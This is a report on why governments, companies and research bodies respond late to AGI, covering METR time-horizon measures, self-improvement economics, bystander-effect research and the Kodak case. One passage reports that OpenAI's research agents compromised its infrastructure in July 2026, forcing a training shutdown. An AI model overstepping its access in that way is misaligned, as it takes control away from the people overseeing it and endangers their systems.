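# Institutional inertia and AGI: why governments, companies and research bodies respond late, and what would make them act earlier

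## What would it mean to treat AGI as a near-term engineering problem?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. Some AI companies now set target dates for it, or for large steps towards it, as they would for a product. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI announced an intern-level AI research assistant for September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher for 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the date for the second goal. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) claimed that the company had reached the first goal and was making "strong progress" towards the second.

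Most public bodies seem to have no plan for March 2028, though the evidence is indirect because an agency can plan without publishing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US policy research organisation RAND, recommends that government agencies add short-timeline AI scenarios to their contingency plans, which would have little point if most already did so. A witness before a Canadian House of Commons committee spoke of "a general missing mood" about where AI is going, while the companies expect within a few years to approach systems that could replace all cognitive labour (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). An agency with no plan for March 2028 may be slow, but it may also have grounds for thinking the date is wrong.

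### Definitions of AGI

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which can mean machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, with GPT-4 scoring 27 per cent and GPT-5 scoring 57 per cent. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

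Forecasts for AGI differ by decades depending on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

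Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people predicting different stages. A capability first exists inside the company that built it, then spreads into products, and only later affects productivity, employment or security. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be right. The stage an institution should watch depends on its job. A labour ministry can reasonably watch the last, but a cybersecurity agency has to watch the first, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it widely.

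OpenAI's March 2028 target is for research automation, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. A system could meet that target without being AGI on most of the other definitions. People already disagree about whether a product on sale is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model that people may look back on it as the moment AGI was created. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one software set-up and 62.7 per cent with a neutral one, but the benchmark's organisers replied that a perfect score does not prove that AGI has been created. An institution that waits for agreement that AGI has arrived could therefore wait a long time.

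### What an engineering problem requires

An institution that treats something as an engineering problem gives it a specification, a schedule with error bars, a budget, tests, a list of known failure modes and a named person who answers for the result. OpenAI's research programme has most of these in some form. The written specification for its "research intern" describes a system that works under human direction on clearly defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. Spending is also visible. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026.

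In the same update, OpenAI reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI made these estimates itself, which is a weakness. Failures are also on record. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself. OpenAI has not published error bars for the 2028 date. Pachocki announced the date, but that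 does not establish who is accountable if OpenAI misses it or meets it unsafely.

For a government, the engineering problem is how to respond. A cybersecurity agency, for example, might start by specifying a capability that would change its work, such as an AI system completing multiweek software projects unaided. Sarma and colleagues suggest this as one of the conditions for revising longer timelines. The agency would then estimate a range of dates, pay for independent testing, write down how its defences could fail, and put one official in charge of acting when tests show that a system has the capability.

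An institution that treats AGI as speculation does none of this. It may hold a panel or commission a horizon scan, and nobody's duties depend on the answer. If it treats AGI as a distant scientific question, it funds research and waits for the result, which is sensible when a late answer costs little. The engineering attitude doesn't require confidence that AGI is close. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want AGI forecasts used in the same way. (Their own text is a small sign of the times: language models drafted most of it, and the researchers checked and revised the drafts.)

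### The time horizon measure

A schedule needs some measure of progress. The most widely used one comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In a standard form of such a curve, a model with horizon *h* succeeds at a task of human length *t* with probability

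P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. Demanding 80 per cent success gives a much shorter horizon. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person 12 hours. It means even odds on tasks of that length that resemble METR's.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of task-completion time horizons: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the Opus estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the upper limit of its ability. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really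 mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. In May 2026, METR said on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a second-hand figure from The Information, which puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week. This doesn't contradict the 16-hour warning, which concerned the older tasks. The new suite also includes work that calls for judgement, and the models did worse on it. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows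 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Estimates of the doubling time differ by a factor of about two:

| Source | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026, full series since 2019 | about 196 days |
| UK AI Security Institute, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026, for the 80% horizon | 4.2 months |
| Faisal, on METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months |
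| METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026, since 2024 only | 89 days |

Differences in doubling time compound. If AI can do tasks of one working week in September 2026, then 18 months later, at OpenAI's date, it would do tasks of about 7 working weeks with a doubling time of 196 days, 32 with 3.6 months, and 71 with 89 days. Nobody should plan on any one of these numbers, but a planner who uses only the slowest rate is assuming a very different 2028 from one who uses the fastest.

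In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin doubts that the measure supports any such inference. METR's original tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, seldom require economising on a scarce resource and rarely penalise mistakes. METR itself disclosed these limits, which make the time horizon a better guide to the rate of progress on checkable work than to what a model can do in an office.

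### Inertia, and three things that resemble it

Institutional inertia is an organisation's failure to change as fast as its surroundings even when it has the evidence and a reason to act. The pacing problem is the broader claim that technology changes faster than the law and the agencies meant to govern it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) pairs the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences and hard to control once they are visible. The pacing problem and the dilemma could both exist even if every agency were well run.

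The response lag is the time from the first usable warning to a measure in force. It has four stages: noticing, believing, deciding and carrying out. The International AI Safety Report, an annual expert assessment backed by some 30 countries, is a modest example. Its first edition appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a year was too long, and had issued the first interim update. All four stages took about nine months, even for researchers who followed the field daily and had only to change a publishing schedule.

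The length of a response lag depends on what counts as a response. Liu, writing about robots, counts a response as substantive once it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. This report uses a stricter definition of response lag because a formal review can run for years before any measure takes effect.

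An organisation may respond late because it looked at the evidence for near-term AGI and didn't believe it, so a long lag doesn't prove inertia. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, gives reasons for such doubt. Using company data on real research work, he estimates AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures include an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, yet benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would reach those benchmark estimates in under two years, so their current level alone is weak evidence against near-term AGI. Naam's stronger argument is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly than that between June and October 2026. An agency that decides against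 a 2028 plan after reading him isn't showing inertia, even if its decision turns out to be mistaken.

Deliberate delay is inaction for stated reasons. In the safety report's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. The European Union chose delay in 2026, when it amended its AI Act to postpone some duties for high-risk systems until August 2028, five months after OpenAI's target.

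Sometimes an organisation decides to act and an opponent stops it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable AI models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models. Whether this was blocked action or deliberate inaction depends on whether one is judging the legislature or Newsom, a distinction that is lost when one judges "government" as a whole.

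### Lead time

Lead time is the period between the first usable warning and the harm or change it warns of. A response is in time only if the response lag is shorter than the lead time. Moving quickly by its own standards therefore doesn't guarantee that an organisation will respond in time, and even a response that takes a decade can be early if the lead time is long enough.

AI may shorten its own development time. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other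 inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

Whether such a speed-up can feed itself is a separate matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for it. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, *Ȧ* the flow of improvements to them and *C* the capability of AI models. An elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1 per cent change in another causes. With human labour and computing power held constant, progress accelerates by itself if

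ε(*Ȧ*,*A*) + ε(*Ȧ*,*C*) × ε(*C*,*A*) > 1

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product represents the new loop, in which better algorithms make better models, which find better algorithms. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, each one-point gain on a standard capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The observed figure is about 9 per cent and rising. They add that AI does not yet do all the research it could, because firms adopt it slowly and regulators may intervene.

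Historians can measure the lead time for past technologies, but for AGI it has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on whose date one accepts. If the event is OpenAI's automated researcher, the lead time is 29 months from the company's announcement in October 2025, or 16 months from METR's November 2026 results. An agency that needs three years to turn a warning into a working measure would be late in both cases, but it would have most of two decades to spare if AGI arrives in 2047, the survey median.

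## Why do organisations respond late to changes they can see coming?

An organisation can lose time at any of the four stages of the response lag, and social scientists have a different explanation for each. Their evidence comes from studies of newspapers, patent records and companies that make chip-printing machines, and from an experiment with students in a smoky room. None of it concerns AI, so applying it to AGI is an inference. It still matters which explanation is right, because a better forecast won't help an agency that already believes the forecast but can't reorganise.

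### Noticing

An organisation divides its work among departments, and each department learns what to look out for. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark traced what this does to firms when a technology changes. They separate knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components work together, which they call architectural knowledge. An innovation can disturb either, both or neither:

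| | Components interact as before | Components interact differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Same component concepts** | Incremental: a better fan motor | Architectural: a portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans |
| **New component concepts** | Modular: a digital telephone in place of an analogue one | Radical: central air conditioning in place of fans |

A firm that has made ceiling fans for years understands every part of a portable fan but not how the parts behave together in a small free-standing machine, and it may not realise that it has to learn this.

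While a product's design is stable, a firm's engineers stop discussing how the whole product fits together because they regard the question as settled. They talk mainly to the teams whose parts touch theirs, learn which information they can ignore, and attack new problems with the methods that solved the old ones. These habits save time as long as the parts keep interacting in the same way. When the interactions change, the engineers either miss the important information or mistake it for a sign of a minor fault in one component.

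Henderson and Clark's main evidence is the history of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments was a leading maker of aligners that pressed the pattern mask against the wafer. Canon then sold an aligner that held the mask a tiny distance from the wafer, so the mechanism that set the gap had to work much more closely with the rest of the machine. Kasper's engineers examined the Canon machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Leading firms repeatedly lost their position when a new generation of aligners arrived, even after investing heavily in that generation.

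Governments also divide their work. An education ministry looks for cheating, a labour ministry for job losses and a cybersecurity agency for new kinds of attack. If Henderson and Clark's mechanism carries over, each will be quick to notice where AI disrupts its own work and slow to notice effects that arise between ministries. For example, a science ministry might see OpenAI's planned automated researcher as a source of higher productivity and a security agency might see it as a new risk, while nobody has the job of asking what happens once AI speeds up AI development.

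Applying this finding to ministries is a large extrapolation, because Henderson and Clark studied only the aligner industry and already knew which firms had lost. Governments also have cabinets and central offices that are supposed to look across departments. The mechanism predicts that organisations will notice changes late only where nobody does that job, and an outsider can check this before anything goes wrong.

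### Believing

When a department notices a sign of change, its staff still have to decide what it means, and they look to one another for the answer. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) gave students a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three, and others sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke.

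| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% of students |
| Three students | Someone in 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% of students |

If three students had each reported independently at the lone students' rate of 75 per cent, at least one would have reported in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38 per cent. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

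The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is privately unsure, tries to look calm and checks how the others are reacting. Because everyone does this, they all take each other's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. The students who had kept quiet gave a different account. They told the experimenters that they hadn't thought there was a fire. They took the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room.

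### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AGI, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He observes that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people leave when the alarm rings and hesitate when they see smoke. He concludes that the alarm works by creating common knowledge that there may be a fire. Everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

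Yudkowsky argues that there will be signs of AGI's approach but no clear alarm, because people can explain away any milestone short of AGI itself. They will often have good reason to, since the first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, the main lesson was that a computer could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, relied on more general methods, but he conceded that others could argue the opposite. Leading researchers' own criteria don't help either. He expects them to believe that AGI is near when they can see how to build it with their present tools, when their work stops feeling difficult, or when a machine strikes them as clever in conversation, and he thinks it will be too late by then.

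Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't see that it is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel tentatively offered two examples, one of which was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that their belief that AGI was far off didn't rest on any model of progress.

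Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was fifty years, and he doesn't count the breakthroughs for which experts predicted the timing correctly. One reader of the essay pointed out that a forecaster who is surprised may not have made a mistake. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect 20 more rolls, including just before the 1 comes up. A forecaster in that position would be right to say "a long way off" every time.

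An institution in that position should care less about the expected date than about the chance that the event arrives before it can respond. If the event has probability *p* each year and the response lag is *L* years, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If a change has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is 20 years, but an agency that takes three years to respond has a 14 per cent chance of being too late. Whether that risk justifies acting now depends on what the action costs.

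Yudkowsky's survey evidence is better than his anecdotes. A team led by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed researchers who had presented at two leading AI conferences in 2015. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they put the even-odds date 44 years away. It asked others, chosen at random, about every occupation instead, and they put the date 121 years away. A second reader objected that this group had first answered questions about individual occupations, which may have pushed the date back. Either way, a change in the questions moved the answer by 77 years. The 2023 survey showed a similar gap. Such figures are a poor reason either to believe or to disbelieve in near-term AGI.

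Yudkowsky's prediction that milestones would not convince people AGI was near has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed all of them, and few people drew that conclusion. The argument over GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores also left few people convinced.

### Grace's reply

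Grace (2021) answers Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*, tentatively accepting that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious but doubting that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participants who sat among actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She also cites the 1979 Woolworths fire, which killed ten people, all in the store's restaurant, where some diners had been unwilling to leave their meals. She is unsure how much the alarm affected the outcome.

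Grace thinks that when alarms do work, they mostly work in other ways. They wake people, give a nervous person an impersonal reason to leave, and make an unbearable noise. In a school or dormitory, someone in authority insists that everybody goes outside. Most of these effects depend on people having built the alarm and agreed beforehand what it would mean, so she sees the lack of an AGI alarm as partly a failure to build one.

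More broadly, she argues that societies seldom wait for a single moment of agreement. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and someone gets up to look. Concern about climate change and the ozone layer grew in roughly this way, as evidence accumulated and a few people risked embarrassment early. Fear of judgement slows the process but doesn't stop it. People should therefore correct for that bias and keep reading the evidence, rather than assume that no clearer sign will ever come and act at once.

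The record since 2017 partly supports both of them. No AI result has produced general agreement that AGI is close, but governments' backing for the International AI Safety Report is the kind of gradual escalation that Grace describes. In practice, they disagree about whether escalation can finish within the lead time. Grace herself writes that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and if the lead time is short, just slowing the process could make the response late.

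Grace also doubts that the smoke experiment shows a bias, since there was no fire and the groups that stayed were right. Three people who each doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more evidence between them than one person has, and the lone student may be the one who overreacts. This is a fair objection to treating the experiment as proof of irrationality, but it is weaker as a defence of the groups, because each member had little to judge by except the others' deliberately blank faces.

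Other experiments suggest that embarrassment is only part of the explanation. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, let participants overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Those who believed that others could hear it too were slower to report it, though nobody could see what they did. Darley and Latané attributed this to a weaker sense of personal responsibility. *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations* reports results consistent with this explanation. Five-year-olds helped an experimenter less often when bystanders were free to help, but not when a barrier kept the bystanders from helping, so the mere presence of other people didn't explain the effect.

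Groups also don't always do worse than individuals. Rutkowski and colleagues (1983), in *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention*, found that larger numbers discouraged helping in loosely connected groups and encouraged it in close-knit ones. Daniel Stalder re-examined a meta-analysis of the early studies and found that, when bystanders could not communicate freely, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person, because each bystander may be less likely to act but there are more of them. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a teaching text, describes the first large test on real street disputes, which covered three countries and contradicted the theory. Yudkowsky expected the research to survive psychology's replication crisis. The finding that individuals are less likely to act when others are present has held up better than the claim that a crowd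 leaves people without help.

Stalder's distinction matters for AGI because one body can raise a warning, but a response usually needs several. The rival explanations also lead to different expectations. If embarrassment holds officials back, they should express more worry in private than in public, and one respected person speaking openly should free many others to do the same. If the trouble is diffuse responsibility, each ministry should assume that another is dealing with the problem, and making one of them answerable would help more. Some officials will also have seen the warning signs and concluded that they are harmless.

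### Deciding: who takes the blame

An official who privately believes a warning may still have good personal reasons to keep quiet. Suppose that a false alarm would cost the official blame *F*, that silence about a real danger would cost blame *M*, and that the danger is real with probability *p*. Raising the alarm carries less expected blame only if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a real danger is nine times as bad for an official as raising a false alarm, the official should speak up once the probability of danger passes 10 per cent. If 20 agencies stay silent together and share the blame equally, that threshold rises to 69 per cent, though the danger to the public is the same. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how officials can all stay silent while each responds sensibly to their own incentives.

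In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed that company managers who care about their reputations may ignore what they know and copy one another, because a mistake harms a manager's reputation less when others have made it too.

Some evidence suggests that politicians face similar incentives. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about 15 dollars of later damage. Officials can also lose their jobs after false alarms. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job the next year. The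 wrong forecast wasn't the only reason, because some people had developed a rare paralysing illness after vaccination.

Sometimes the incentives favour too much caution. A drug regulator who approves a dangerous medicine will face its victims, while the patients who suffer because a good medicine came late rarely know it. The incentives depend on which mistake people can trace to a particular person. People could trace a false alarm about AGI to whoever raised it, whereas dozens of governments would share the failure to prepare. If this is right, officials will wait for something they can point to, such as an international report or another government's decision, and then many will act at around the same time. Grace compares impersonal evidence of this kind to buying from IBM or hiring McKinsey, which managers can defend even if the result is bad. As an account of how governments behave on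 AGI, this is plausible but so far untested. It also doesn't cover cases in which officials want to act but someone at a veto point, a stage where one actor can block a decision, stops them.

### Deciding: money and routines

When an organisation decides to respond, it usually decides to spend money, which is easier than changing how it works. In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of how American newspapers responded to digital publishing, Clark Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organisation invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes that use the investment.

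Gilbert found that a sense of threat made newspapers more willing to spend money but less willing to change how they worked. They invested heavily in the internet once their managers saw it as a danger to the print business. But the same fear led senior managers to make more of the decisions themselves, cut back on experiments and rely on what their staff already knew how to do. The result was often a well-funded website that reproduced the printed paper. The newspapers that avoided this tended to bring in outsiders, put the online business in a separate unit and treat it there as an opportunity. The new unit could develop its own routines only once the sense of threat had faded.

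If this applies to governments, a frightening AI result would bring forward spending but not much adaptation. A research council would run a larger grant round on its usual two-year cycle, and a ministry would commission more of the reports it already commissions. Anyone who measures the response by its budget would overestimate it. Campaigners who raise the alarm to speed things up might get the money but make the routines harder to change.

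Gilbert's evidence comes from a few detailed cases in one industry, so it is better at showing how the mechanism works than how common it is. The newspapers he studied also faced a threat to their revenue, which many public agencies don't. But his distinction between money and routines makes "inertia" easier to test, because a researcher can observe the two separately, and the theory would be wrong if they always changed together.

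### Carrying out

Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the best-known account of why organisations find it hard to carry out change in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). Their surprising claim is that organisations resist change because of the qualities that keep them alive. The argument runs as follows:

1. Customers, funders, courts and legislators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did.
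2. Organisations that lack these qualities lose support and are more likely to disappear.
3. To perform reliably and account for its actions, an organisation has to reproduce much the same structure from one day to the next. It does so through standard routines and through goals that its members take for granted.
4. Structures that reproduce themselves well are hard to change.
5. Selection therefore leaves a population of organisations with strong inertia.

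Kelly and Amburgey (1991) illustrate the demand for accountability with health care, where a provider must be able to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. A hospital can't meet that demand if every doctor improvises. In their diagram of the theory, age and size add to inertia, inertia makes an organisation less likely to try to change its core, and trying to change it raises the risk of failure. The core consists of the organisation's stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and strategy towards the people it serves. An organisation that rebuilds these loses some of its reliability, and for a while it is as vulnerable as a new one.

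Hannan and Freeman treat inertia as relative to the speed of an organisation's surroundings, so an agency with the same staff and procedures could be adaptive in one decade and inert in the next. An agency might need three years to rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff. If the technology it oversees doubles in capability every ten years, that technology will have improved by about 23 per cent when the agency finishes. If the agency oversees AI and time horizons double every 196 days, the slowest estimate, they will be about 48 times longer by then. With the 3.6-month estimate, they will be about a thousand times longer, though neither trend will necessarily last three years.

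The theory therefore predicts that competent and trusted agencies will be slow to change, since they have the most reliability to lose. A tax authority that pays refunds correctly every year has good reason not to rebuild itself around a technology that may disappoint. A later formal version of the theory adds that selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations can't foresee the consequences of changing, and AGI seems a clear case of that. New bodies are likely to adapt faster but fail more often.

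The theory fits governments less well than firms, because it depends on organisations dying and public agencies may not die often enough. Herbert Kaufman found in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) that 148 of 175 American federal bodies that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. David Lewis, using a different sample, reported in 2002 that 62 per cent of the agencies created since 1946 had been terminated. If Kaufman's finding is closer to the truth, selection can't explain much of the inertia in government. Routines might still make agencies resist change, but legislators would have created those routines by writing procedures into law.

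### When "inertia" only renames the delay

If inertia is defined relatively, as changing more slowly than the surroundings, then "the agency was late because it was inert" is true by definition and explains nothing. The stories people tell about Kodak are often circular in this way. Henderson and Clark's theory can be misused similarly, since it is easy to decide after a firm has failed that the innovation must have been architectural.

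Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring the supposed cause of a delay separately from the delay itself. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* does this for the claim that organisations slow down as they get older. It uses patent citations to place firms on a map of technologies and measures how fast each firm moves across it. Older firms moved more slowly. This is better evidence than a list of old firms that collapsed, because a firm can collapse for many reasons. However, the study tracks what firms invent, and a firm could change its inventions without changing its structure, or the reverse.

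An agency may respond late because of inertia or because it chose to wait, and even a good measure of its speed doesn't show which. To find out, researchers need the agency's own papers or evidence of how it acted on something it agreed was urgent. If it took four years to adopt a security standard that its managers considered urgent, it would probably be slow on AGI too, whatever they came to believe about when AGI would arrive.

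## Do the usual examples of late response hold up?

To tell whether an organisation delayed out of inertia or by choice, researchers need its own records. Historians and auditors have examined such records for three cases often cited as warnings for AI: Kodak's decline, the first weeks of COVID-19 and the long use of leaded petrol. In each case, somebody had a usable warning well before the harm. But the delays arose at different stages, and Kodak may not have been late.

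| | Kodak and digital cameras | COVID-19 tests, United States | COVID-19 tests, South Korea | Leaded petrol, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First usable warning** | 1975: its own prototype | December 2019: cases in China | December 2019: cases in China | 1922: health officials' letters |
| **Acceptance** | 1981: Sony shows a rival camera | Mid-January 2020 | January 2020 | 1925 as a possible danger, about 1970 as a real one |
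| **Decision** | In steps, 1982 to 1994 | Mid-January: one government kit. 29 February: other laboratories' tests | 28 January 2020 | 1973 |
| **Effect** | 2003: digital business breaks even | March 2020 | 7 February 2020 | 1986: most of the lead gone. 1996: ban |
| **Where most time went** | Carrying out | Carrying out | Carrying out, though it took only 10 days | Believing and deciding |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement, above all the year in which American officials accepted that leaded petrol was harmful.

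### Kodak

In 1975 Steve Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built the first portable digital camera. He later said that because the camera used no film, the managers' reaction was "that's cute—but don't tell anyone about it". *How Kodak Failed* (2018) repeats the quotation and blames the company's decades of decline directly on its strategy towards digital photography. In this account, Kodak foresaw the shift to digital before anyone else but refused to believe it.

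*The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) gives a different history. Kodak put 22 researchers to work on electronic image sensors in 1972, three years before Sasson finished his prototype. Kodak patented his camera but did not sell it. Managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television screen, the pictures were coarse, and the cameras would have cost too much.

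Kodak's managers judged the market of 1975 correctly, as Sony's later attempt to sell an electronic camera showed. In August 1981 Sony demonstrated the Mavica, which had about 280,000 pixels, when a frame of 35 mm film held the equivalent of 10 million. Sony expected to charge about $660. Poor pictures, high costs and the effort to agree on a standard disc kept the camera off the market for another six years, and by then Sony was aiming it mainly at newspapers. Canon had brought out an electronic camera first, in 1986, for $2,595.

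The Mavica did change minds at Kodak. Vince Barabba, then its head of market intelligence, recalls in *The Decision Loom* that he studied the threat and concluded that digital photography could replace film, but that the company had roughly ten years to prepare. If anything, Kodak had longer than that. Film sales began to fall only in 2001, and digital cameras didn't outsell film cameras until 2002.

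Kodak spent heavily during those two decades. It built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986. In 1991 it launched a digital camera for professionals, priced at $20,000 or more, and sold 974 of them in about three years. A cheaper model it made for Apple sold 80,000 in its first year. In 2004 and 2005 Kodak had the largest share of the American digital camera market. Kodak seemed to investors at the time to be overreacting. One stock analyst complained about its "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he thought was costing it $200 million to $400 million a year.

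Kodak couldn't earn from digital cameras what it had earned from film. Its digital business did not break even until 2003. According to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018), the photography division made an operating profit of $1.4 billion on sales of $10.2 billion in 2000. In 2011, the last full year before Kodak's bankruptcy in January 2012, film earned $34 million and digital cameras lost $349 million.

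In the MIT Sloan Management Review article *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, Willy Shih (2016) explains why the profits never came. Few companies could compete in film because it was hard to make, but digital cameras were easy to copy because a good engineer could build one from parts that suppliers would sell to anybody. Semiconductors, he adds, were also well outside Kodak's expertise. Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business for several years, so he has a personal interest in the kinder version of events, but the profit figures support him.

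Kodak also tried to leave photography. In 1988 it bought a drug company, Sterling, for $5.1 billion, and took on so much debt that it sold the business in 1994. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, recalled that only film was generating significant cash and that it could not fund the other businesses as well. Fujifilm, Kodak's smaller rival, also moved into pharmaceuticals and cosmetics, and it survived. So a film company could survive the collapse of film, but moving faster into digital cameras probably wouldn't have saved Kodak. It led the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005, but this did not replace the profits from film, and a few years later smartphones began to destroy that market.

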